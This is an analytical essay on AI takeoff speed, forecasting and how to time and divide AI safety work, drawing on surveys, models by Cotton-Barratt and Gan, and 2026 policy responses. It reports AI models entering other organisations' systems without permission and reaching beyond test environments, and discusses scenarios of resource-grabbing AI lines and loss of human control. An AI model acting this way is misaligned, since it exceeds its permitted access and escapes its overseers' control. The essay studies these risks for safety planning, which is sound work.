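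The argument is that, because people can copy and modify digital minds, at least one line of AI systems will eventually try to gather as many resources as it can, and its descendants will inherit the tendency. This does little harm while the solar system still has plenty of unused material. When that runs out, the lines that took the most will have the most power, and the kinder ones will have to become more like them or lose power. If these minds think a thousand times faster than people, centuries of such change could happen in a few months.

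A small difference in growth rates is enough to shift control of resources over time. If the AIs controlling 99% of AI-controlled resources grew their share by 10% a year and the AIs controlling the other 1% grew theirs by 20%, the second group would control half of the total after about 53 years, even if nobody attacked anyone.

Arnold used the computer game Factorio, in which a stranded traveller builds factories on an alien planet, to illustrate the pressure on kinder systems. He tried to play without harming the native creatures, but the only oil he could find lay under one of their colonies. He found another way, but it took considerable time, and he noticed how tempting it was not to bother. The human rulers of empires have often given in to the same temptation.

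He concluded that somebody has to create permanent safeguards against this kind of competition early in the takeoff, while the AI systems that care about people still hold most of the power. He called this a moderately confident guess, and he doubts that a takeoff would go as well as he assumed.

One person replied to Arnold that unbeatable defences might be possible, which would let people keep the Earth even if they lost the rest of the universe to faster-growing rivals. Another thought that AI systems might simply turn out to be aligned, although nobody had been able to prove this beforehand. Superintelligent systems might also see the danger and agree among themselves to prevent it. Arnold accepted that such an agreement would solve the problem, but only if they reached it before too many of them had stopped caring.

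The reply most relevant to early work is about what someone could have done in 1712 after seeing one of the first steam engines. A very far-sighted observer might have imagined steam-powered mills, ships and trains, but nobody could have foreseen electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet. A detailed plan for a good future would certainly have failed and might have done harm. A plan that gave one authority permanent control over technology would have been especially dangerous. Arnold agreed that nobody can plan the whole course of such a change, but thought people could still rule out some approaches in advance.

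The history of the steam engine is a strong objection to designing permanent safeguards now. Ord similarly argues that the companies, technologies and governments that matter could all be different even within nine years, so people who plan for a later arrival should rely less on the details of today's world. The objection is weaker against the kinds of early work that Ord favoured in 2014, such as training people who can change direction and building institutions that can revise their own rules. Someone in 1712 could not have drafted a treaty on nuclear weapons, but could have helped found a scientific society that was still useful when such a treaty was needed.

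## Whether a warning would come in time

Anyone who postpones safety work needs a way to know when to start it. Robin Hanson expects concrete problems to be the signal while they are still small. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no sign would settle the argument until general AI was already running.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky's essay starts from a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. When students sat in groups of three, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

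Each student was unsure whether the smoke mattered and looked at the others, who were also trying to seem calm. A fire alarm ends this uncertainty. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

People can always explain away signs of progress in AI, as they can the smoke. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought. AlphaGo used more general methods, so Yudkowsky took its victory more seriously, but he did not know whether it meant AGI was ten years away, and he thought nobody else did either.

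Inventors have had little warning of their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Most people first heard of atomic weapons after Hiroshima. When an invention arrives depends on what the best-informed people know, but most experts estimate that date from how hard the problem looks to them.

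Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50% to 60% on the schemas, and within months one reached about 70%. That was still below the level the researchers had ruled out, but Yudkowsky concluded that people who struggled to say what AI could not do in two years had no basis for confidence about the next ten.

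His historical cases are weaker evidence than they look, because he chose inventors who were badly wrong. Long forecasts are sometimes right. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most respondents to a survey published in 1973 thought that something like human-level AI would take at least fifty years, and it did. The cases do show that experts can sound equally confident whether an invention is two or fifty years away, so their confidence is a poor guide to timing.

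One reader of the essay compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. A forecaster could therefore make no mistakes and still give no warning. Another reader, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, replied that the absence of visible signs is still weak evidence that AGI is not close.

A third pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Companies and governments could agree on a milestone in advance and rehearse what they would do when AI reached it. The milestone might be somewhat arbitrary, but people would not have to work out its meaning during an emergency. Yudkowsky had complained that people who wanted to wait never offered such a schedule, stating what work they would do and what date or event would start it.

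### What gradual progress has shown

If progress is gradual, as some people expect, each warning from a weaker system adds to the evidence, so opinion can change over several years without any one event that convinces everybody.

Several such warnings have already come. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

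In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported METR's rough estimate of how much AI is speeding up its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

This is the kind of warning that gradual progress should give, but it surprised forecasters who had been watching for it. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would arrive before 2029. By November, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the measurement gave about a year's warning, or less.

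The warnings have not produced agreement either. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

| Researchers' view of AGI | Share |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
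| It could arrive within two years | 24.3% |
| It will take three to five years | 19.4% |
| It is impossible | 3.9% |

More than half also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small and the percentages are rough, but about one researcher in five would tell someone who planned to start work "when AGI arrives" that it already has.

In 2017 Yudkowsky predicted that shortly before AGI, sceptics would still point out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, although reviewers rejected the papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Each time AI reached a milestone, people moved on to the next one.

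*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) updates the answer to the question Yudkowsky put to the panel, saying that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI will not be able to do soon. Some of them say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task before long, but seem to live as they did before. This is uncomfortably close to how the students in the smoke behaved.

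### The record of expert forecasts

Surveys of experts might seem to give a better warning than individual events. A government could, for example, decide to act once the typical expert expected human-level AI within twenty years. For each survey, the table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving.

| Survey | When researchers answered | Respondents | Year of 50% chance | Years away |
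|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | About 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The date near 2040 that people quoted when Alexander wrote the *FAQ* came from the earliest of these surveys, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Its median respondent also gave a 90% chance by 2075. Only 29 of the 170 respondents were among the hundred most-cited AI researchers, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Seventy-two had attended a conference on AGI, and this group gave the earliest dates.

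AI Impacts instead surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It defined human-level AI as machines that could, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and it asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This broader group first put the date about twenty years later than Müller and Bostrom's sample had, but over the next eight years its estimate moved to almost the same date as theirs.

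The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved about twelve years closer. Experts had given little sign of it beforehand. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in late 2019, a few months before GPT-3 appeared, AI researchers put the date for an even chance at 2060. A small group who had also answered the earlier survey had moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076, although the change was not statistically significant.

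These surveys would have given poor warning. Someone who planned to start safety work once the surveys put human-level AI less than thirty years away would have started in 2013, and the 2016 survey would then have made that look premature. Someone who used twenty years as the threshold would have started only after seeing the answers from December 2024, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, anyone who waited for that publication had at most fifteen months before AI could replace a company's research staff.

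The newest round has other limits. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts drew its sample. These researchers are also the most likely to know what is coming, which is Yudkowsky's point about the best-informed people.

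Answers also depend heavily on wording. In the newest AI Impacts round, the 50% date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. This makes little sense, since a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job. Yudkowsky took a similar gap in 2016 as a sign that respondents were not using any real model of progress. Readers of his essay offered a milder explanation. Respondents asked about occupations had first given dates for several particular jobs, and may have put the date for all jobs later to stay consistent.

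The surveys did contain a warning outside the middle of the range. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents in 2023 gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027, though the typical forecast was still 2047. For a danger this large, a 10% chance within four years might reasonably have been enough to start work.

Short-range forecasts have a better record, though a mixed one. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on AI's benchmark scores in 2025, but underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. On one difficult programming test, though, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*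 reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

### From hard to solved in fourteen months

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. When its hardest section, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48, or 13%, later that year. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. That September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the section saturated, meaning it had become too easy to show differences between the best models.

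The results show no sign that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage, although OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 original problems with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, a difference that could be due to chance.

A person who had planned to act when AI could solve half of the problems would have had less than nine months before it solved nearly all of them. Test scores often rise this quickly because the problems are of similar difficulty, so a model that can solve some of them is close to solving the rest. The score is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is, but anyone who plans to use a test score as the signal to start work may have little time between a result that looks reassuring and one that doesn't.

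### What AI researchers think about starting now

AI Impacts has also asked researchers about the value of early work. It showed them Stuart Russell's version of the evil genie problem, in which an AI with an incomplete objective often pushes whatever the objective leaves out to extremes. It then asked how important and how hard the problem was, and how valuable it was to work on it today compared with other problems in AI.

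In 2016, 63% of AI researchers surveyed thought that working on the alignment problem was less valuable than working on other AI problems, and about 8% thought it more valuable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents took the problem more seriously by 2023, when 41% called it very important and another 13% placed it among the most important problems in the field. Most also thought it harder than other AI problems, but they still did not generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time.

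A researcher could hold all of these views if they believed the work could wait, or agreed with Andrew Ng that nobody yet knew how to do it productively. But AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) found that the share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research in general higher priority had risen from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022.

The surveys also covered the length of takeoff. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that human-level AI existed and estimate the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years and within thirty. In 2022 the median answers were 10% and 60%. Müller and Bostrom asked a similar question about superintelligence a decade earlier and got medians of 10% and 75%.

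Taken at face value, the 2022 answers leave a 40% chance that takeoff lasts more than thirty years, which would be slow enough for Alexander's "later". But respondents may not have thought hard about the question. In the same survey, the typical respondent gave about even odds to an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, which is hard to reconcile with such a slow takeoff.

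More recent interviews suggest greater urgency. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. In AI Impacts' newest round, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier.

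### How quickly governments reacted

A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Yudkowsky doubted that governments would, because of what he called the law of continued failure. He argued that a country that protects every bank account with a nine-digit number will not suddenly become competent when a hundred million of those numbers are stolen, because a country able to respond well would have used better passwords in the first place.

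Events in late 2026 provide a partial test of whether a warning would come in time. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. By 9 September, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was answering questions in Parliament about the warnings. A former minister, Darren Jones, called for a new international treaty, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

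| Response | Date | Days after 9 September 2026 | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | 20 | No |
| Burnham warns of a tipping point and proposes a Manchester Compact | 30 November 2026 | 82 | No |
| Companies due to have internal safety teams and outside auditors | 31 December 2026 | 113 | No |
| Companies due to have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | 144 | No |
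| Leaders due to agree the Manchester Compact | 27–28 November 2027 | 444 | Undecided |

Counting from 9 September makes the governments look quicker to respond than they were, because the incidents that companies disclosed happened earlier and researchers had been warning about superintelligence for more than a decade.

Donald Trump's administration moved fastest. The Accord asks each company to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. It creates no new legal requirements, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The Accord names no common auditor and sets no standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two companies could both comply while checking very different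 things.

The companies got their deadlines on 3 December, more than two months after signing, and the deadlines vary in strength. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "committed to" having minimum standards by the end of January, but only "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then. An auditor hired on 31 December will need more time to find anything, and the company can decide what to do about any findings. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that Trump also set up a task force on 4 October to report within 120 days, so its report is due by the start of February 2027.

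In Britain, the government's own experts at the AI Security Institute wrote to warn Burnham that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and that there was no reliable evidence that present safety methods would work on much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute remained "highly uncertain" whether AI would outrun people's ability to control it. Burnham still passed the warning on to members of Parliament, which is evidence that officials will not always wait for certainty.

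Burnham's main proposal will take much longer. Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. He plans for leaders to agree the Manchester Compact at their summit that November, but has admitted the world cannot wait until then to act. G20 agreements are usually political promises, not treaties. American support is also doubtful. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

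The only legislation in Burnham's announcement was a cybersecurity bill. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says it will require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to meet stricter security rules, and organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill protects possible victims of AI but does not control how companies build it. Before the 2024 election, Burnham's party had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025) complained that the government had still not introduced a bill to create them, and blamed competing priorities.

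Britain had acted faster when it only needed to create an expert body. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. Sunak announced the institute that November, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Three years later the institute wrote the letter that prompted Burnham's speech. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, said the speed of the technology compared with that of governments kept her up at night.

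These cases suggest that governments can get voluntary promises within weeks and set up an expert body within months. Binding rules take years, as they did with the EU's AI Act. Nothing agreed in the first three months after the September warnings legally requires an AI company to make its models safer. A more frightening event might produce laws much faster. But Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace the research staff of a leading company in 2027, which could be before the leaders meet in Manchester.

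## How to divide effort when the speed is unknown

Nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, so people who work on AI safety have to prepare for several speeds. How much work each speed deserves depends on both its probability and how many other people will ever prepare for it, because an extra researcher usually does more good on a problem that few others work on. If takeoff is slow, far more people will join in later, and work done in 2026 may be a tiny part of the total. The work done before a fast takeoff may be almost all there is, so a fast takeoff can deserve much of today's effort even if it has only a 20% chance of happening.

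### The logarithmic model

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) turns this idea into a formula for problems whose difficulty people cannot estimate even to within a factor of ten. In a separate essay on such problems, Cotton-Barratt assumed that people solve a problem once they have put in a certain amount of work, and gain nothing from the work until then. Someone who has no idea of the amount might think it equally likely to be 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, 1,000 to 10,000, or 10,000 to 100,000.

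Let x be the smallest amount of work that might be enough, y the largest, and z the total that people will actually do. Then:

chance of success = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

The chance rises with the logarithm of total work, so every doubling adds the same amount. In the example, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 adds ten percentage points, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000. Differentiating the formula gives the value of one more unit of work:

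extra chance of success = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x))

One more researcher-year therefore adds about 1 in 7,000 to the chance of success if the total is 1,000 researcher-years, and about 1 in 70,000 if the total is 10,000. The value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to the total.

Cotton-Barratt used this to compare two scenarios. In one, human-level AI arrives within twenty years of 2015, and in the other it arrives during the fifty years after that. The value of a unit of work aimed at early arrival, compared with a unit aimed at late arrival, is the product of three ratios:

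(chance of early ÷ chance of late) × (relevance of early work ÷ relevance of late work) × (total work if late ÷ total work if early)

Relevance accounts for nearsightedness, since people can see more clearly what would help with a problem when it is close. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio, along with one more that Cotton-Barratt needed for a different model.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
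|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival to chance of late arrival | 8 | 0.17–1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of early work to relevance of late work | 5 | 0.5–3 | 1.5 |
| Total work if AI arrives late to total if it arrives early | 5 | 1.4–30 | 10 |
| Work already done for late arrival to work already done for early arrival | 5 | 1–10 | 3 |

With the medians, the formula gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival, although the researchers thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

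This calculation treats the amount of later work as fixed. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work today attracts more work later and the field keeps growing exponentially. If a field has done 100 units of work and somebody adds one, the field is then permanently 1% larger. On a logarithmic scale, that 1% is worth the same whether AI arrives in ten years or fifty, so a late arrival no longer reduces the value of the contribution. The value depends instead on how much work people have already done, and the ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work aimed at late arrival is then about one and a half times as valuable.

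Cotton-Barratt thought the truth probably lay between these results. The estimates varied widely: putting the lowest three into the original formula gives 0.12, and putting in the highest three gives 153. He concluded that neither scenario was likely to outweigh the other by several orders of magnitude, and that work for late arrival should mainly aim to attract more people. He also leaned towards more work on early arrival, partly because he suspected people avoided it for a bad reason, the fear of looking foolish. If early AI has a 1% chance, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it will almost certainly seem to have been wrong, even if the decision was right.

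His dividing line was 2035, and many forecasters now think human-level AI is at least as likely before then as in the following fifty years. Changing the 0.22 to 1 while keeping the other medians raises the first result to 15 and the second to 3, so both favour early arrival. The other ratios have surely also changed since 2015, because the field has grown so much.

### Applying the formula to takeoff speed

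Cotton-Barratt's formula for comparing arrival dates also works for takeoff speeds. Suppose that a fast takeoff has a 20% chance and a slow one 80%, that a slow takeoff brings 100 times as much total safety work as a fast one, and that today's work is equally relevant to both. A unit of work aimed at fast takeoff is then worth (20 ÷ 80) × 1 × 100 = 25 times as much as a unit aimed at slow takeoff.

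The conclusion survives large changes in the probability if the difference in total work is really that big:

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Ratio if slow takeoff brings 10 times the work | Ratio if it brings 100 times the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 5 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 25 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 |

These ratios apply only to the next unit of work, and they fall as more people prepare for a fast takeoff. Suppose researchers can do 1,000 units before takeoff, a fast takeoff leaves no time for more, and a slow one allows another 2,000. At a 20% chance of fast takeoff, the best split is 600 units for the fast case and 400 for the slow one. If a slow takeoff allows another 4,000 units or more, all 1,000 early units should go to the fast case. Much safety work would help at either speed, though, so nobody has to assign it to one case.

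The formula helps people decide what to work on, but it does not mean they must start today, since even a fast takeoff may be decades away. The next table therefore combines date and speed. It keeps the 20% chance of a fast takeoff and adds an even chance of early or late arrival. It also assumes that late arrival brings ten times as much work, as in Cotton-Barratt's median, and that a slow takeoff brings a hundred times as much.

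| Case | Chance | Total work, compared with the smallest case | Share of the weight for today's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival, fast takeoff | 10% | 1 | 87% |
| Late arrival, fast takeoff | 10% | 10 | 9% |
| Early arrival, slow takeoff | 40% | 100 | 3% |
| Late arrival, slow takeoff | 40% | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Each case's weight is its probability divided by its total work. In this example, a case with a one-in-ten chance gets nearly nine-tenths of the total weight. Every number here is an assumption, so the exact shares mean little.

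### When the advice reverses

A takeoff might be so fast that extra work beforehand would make no difference, however few people were already doing it. The logarithmic model leaves this out because it assumes that the next unit of work always has some chance of solving the problem. Cotton-Barratt warned that a different assumption could change the conclusions substantially.

The main alternative is an S-curve, on which early and late work achieve little and the work in between achieves a lot. The slope of a standard S-curve is proportional to the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure, so the curve is about 25 times as steep where success has a 50% chance as where it has a 1% chance. Suppose success has a 1% chance in a fast takeoff and a 50% chance in a slow one, and the other numbers stay the same.

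| How the chance of success rises | Value of work for fast takeoff, compared with slow |
|---|---|
| Steadily with the logarithm of total work | 25 |
| Along an S-curve, with work on a logarithmic scale | About 1 |
| Along an S-curve, with work on an ordinary scale | About 0.01 |

On an ordinary scale, someone should nearly ignore the fast case and work where the odds are close to even. On a logarithmic scale, the steeper slope near even odds almost exactly cancels the advantage of working where few others do.

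A reader raised this objection under an essay by Cotton-Barratt and Ord. The reply was that it should change the calculation only modestly, since none of the arguments about the problem's difficulty seemed very robust. An S-curve was plausible on a logarithmic scale, but expecting one on an ordinary scale would require a very good understanding of the problem and justified confidence in that understanding. This is a good answer for people who know as little about the problem's difficulty as the logarithmic model assumes. But a researcher who has strong reasons to think that alignment needs at least ten years of work should not spend much time preparing for a takeoff that leaves two.

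The best way to divide effort also depends on how likely catastrophe seems. Delaney pointed out in *What timelines to act on* that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the remaining danger probably comes from unusually early AI, so people should work on that. Someone who expects catastrophe might do better to prepare for late AI, because those are the cases in which humanity has a real chance.

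### Preparing for a fast takeoff while trying to avoid one

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to bring much more total safety work than a fast one, and they drew two conclusions from this. Technical research should mostly focus on preparing for a fast takeoff, where early work counts most. But whenever people can influence the speed, they should push for a slow takeoff.

Under the logarithmic model, cutting the chance of a fast takeoff from 20% to 19% in the illustration above gives a 1% chance of a hundredfold increase in safety work. That does as much good as increasing all the work available in the fast case by 26%, because 0.01 × ln(100) = 0.2 × ln(1.26). Where the field is already large, a campaign that lowers the chance of a fast takeoff by one percentage point could be worth more than thousands of researcher-years.

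So a researcher can reasonably assume a fast takeoff when choosing a technical project, but people choosing a strategy for the whole field cannot, because their decisions may change the speed. If they take a fast takeoff for granted, they will overlook the chance to prevent it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Safety researchers had argued against it because it would be hard to understand and control. That would be a serious drawback in a fast takeoff. But an AI that nobody can understand may also be less able to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. If slow takeoffs are much safer, neuromorphic AI might be the better choice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also worried that warnings about recursive self-improvement would encourage someone to try it. That concern matters less now that OpenAI has set a public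 date for an automated AI researcher.

In 2014 they thought the field had taken the advice about technical research seriously, but they were less sure it had given enough weight to slowing takeoff.

### Dividing computing power during takeoff

By late 2026 there were detailed proposals for slowing takeoff. The economist Li Gan modelled several of them, starting from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, takeoff runs from an AI that automates coding to one that beats top experts at virtually everything, and at full speed it takes 18 months. The company gives 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety, and has a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists four options from the AI Futures Project, with example figures:

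- a temporary pause in improving the most capable systems, with all computing power going to customers
- minimum shares of 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research
- a rule that companies may do AI research only with models at least nine months old
- a limit of 1% a month on the existential risk each company creates, as judged by outside assessors.

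Gan separates the risk of having a capable model in use, which builds up every month, from the risk of moving to a stronger one. A pause stops the moves to stronger models, but the risk from models already in use keeps building up. The extra time therefore helps only if researchers use it to make later models safer, and nobody knows how productive that work would be.

In one plan Gan examined, a company does safety research first and develops stronger models later. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. If the company puts all of its computing power into safety research for a year, it can then follow the full-speed development path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half. It reaches every level of capability exactly a year later than it would have without the delay, but has much more computing power left for safety as it develops stronger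 models.

In the example, a plan of this kind cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is barely productive enough for the company to stay under a monthly risk limit of about 1%. Customers lose all of the service's value for the first two years, and 13% of its value over five years. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply, no plan can meet that limit with a delay of at most one year.

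A company could also shift computing power from serving customers to safety work, without delaying development. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) estimates that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for a reader who starts with a lower estimate. The company would do best to devote more computing power to safety, relative to customers, near the start of takeoff, because knowledge gained early protects against all later dangers.

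These results are a reason not to leave all safety work until late in a takeoff. Gan accepts that research may be more productive by then, but waiting doesn't reduce the earlier dangers. The results depend on lessons from weaker models still applying to stronger ones, and Gan's promises become harder to keep if that knowledge loses value. The percentages come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements. Gan represents competitors only by the one-year limit on delay, so the model leaves out how a rival might respond to the pause.

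### How quickly to spend money

Donors face a similar choice, because money they don't spend now can grow and pay for better-informed work later. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which humanity survives if people have done a certain amount of research by the time AGI arrives, and dies out otherwise. If AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, the best plan in that model is to spend nothing on research yet.

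*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a more elaborate model and reaches a different answer. In the model, a single donor controls all the money for reducing AI risk and decides each year how much to save and how much to spend on research and on influence over AI developers. Research slowly goes out of date, and influence gets more expensive as others compete for it. Research and influence together make up the donor's "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-curve. A computer searches for the spending plan that gives the best overall chance across all the dates when AGI might arrive.

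The best plans spent between 5% and 35% of the money each year until 2030, when donors were actually spending at most about 3%.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Even chance of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The hard problem has both the highest and the lowest spending rates because of the S-curve. If AGI is close, the donor has to spend quickly to have any effect, but if it is decades away, the donor can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

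Cook and Corlouer also added a fire alarm, after which the donor knows exactly when AGI will arrive. The possibility of an alarm raised the best rate of early spending, so in this model an expected warning was no reason to put work off. This is probably because the emergency money moves the donor up to the steep part of the S-curve, where earlier work also counts for more. Spending 10% of the money in the six months after an alarm improved the donor's overall result by 36%, compared with no alarm, and spending 20% over a year improved it by 56%. Cook and Corlouer suggest that people who expect a slow takeoff can treat it as a long alarm during which AI helps with the research.

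The model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* is now mostly of historical interest. It has about forty adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each estimate for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". It leaves out safety research that others pay for, which he and his co-author considered its biggest weakness. It also leaves out the possibility that spending could delay AGI. In the forum discussion, one reader noticed that the model's spending always peaked after the most likely date for AGI, and wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model altogether.

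Saving also carries the risk that the money will be lost before it is spent. In estimating the donor's budget, Cook and Corlouer counted $32 billion, of which $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. In their model, halving the starting money lowers the donor's result from 0.317 to 0.219.

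Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), by William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, revisits the argument about saving with much larger sums. It discusses the case for spending most philanthropic money during an intelligence explosion instead of before it. Investments in AI might grow 10 to 100 times by then, and donors could pay for AI researchers without having to find and train people. The paper also discusses the concerns that donors' values may change while they wait, and that good philanthropy may depend on years of practical experience that AI labour cannot speed up. The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

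Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that large donors should give away 30% to 50% of their budgets before the end of 2029, rather than the 5% MacAskill had suggested. Future donors already own shares in AI companies, so their money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the funding. If the donor waits until that money has grown to $10 billion, others may be giving a trillion dollars a year, and the donor's share would be about 1%. This applies Cotton-Barratt's argument to money, since a contribution does more when the total is small. New organisations also need time to grow and earn trust, so few may be ready to use money that arrives only during the explosion.

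### Preparing for early or late AI

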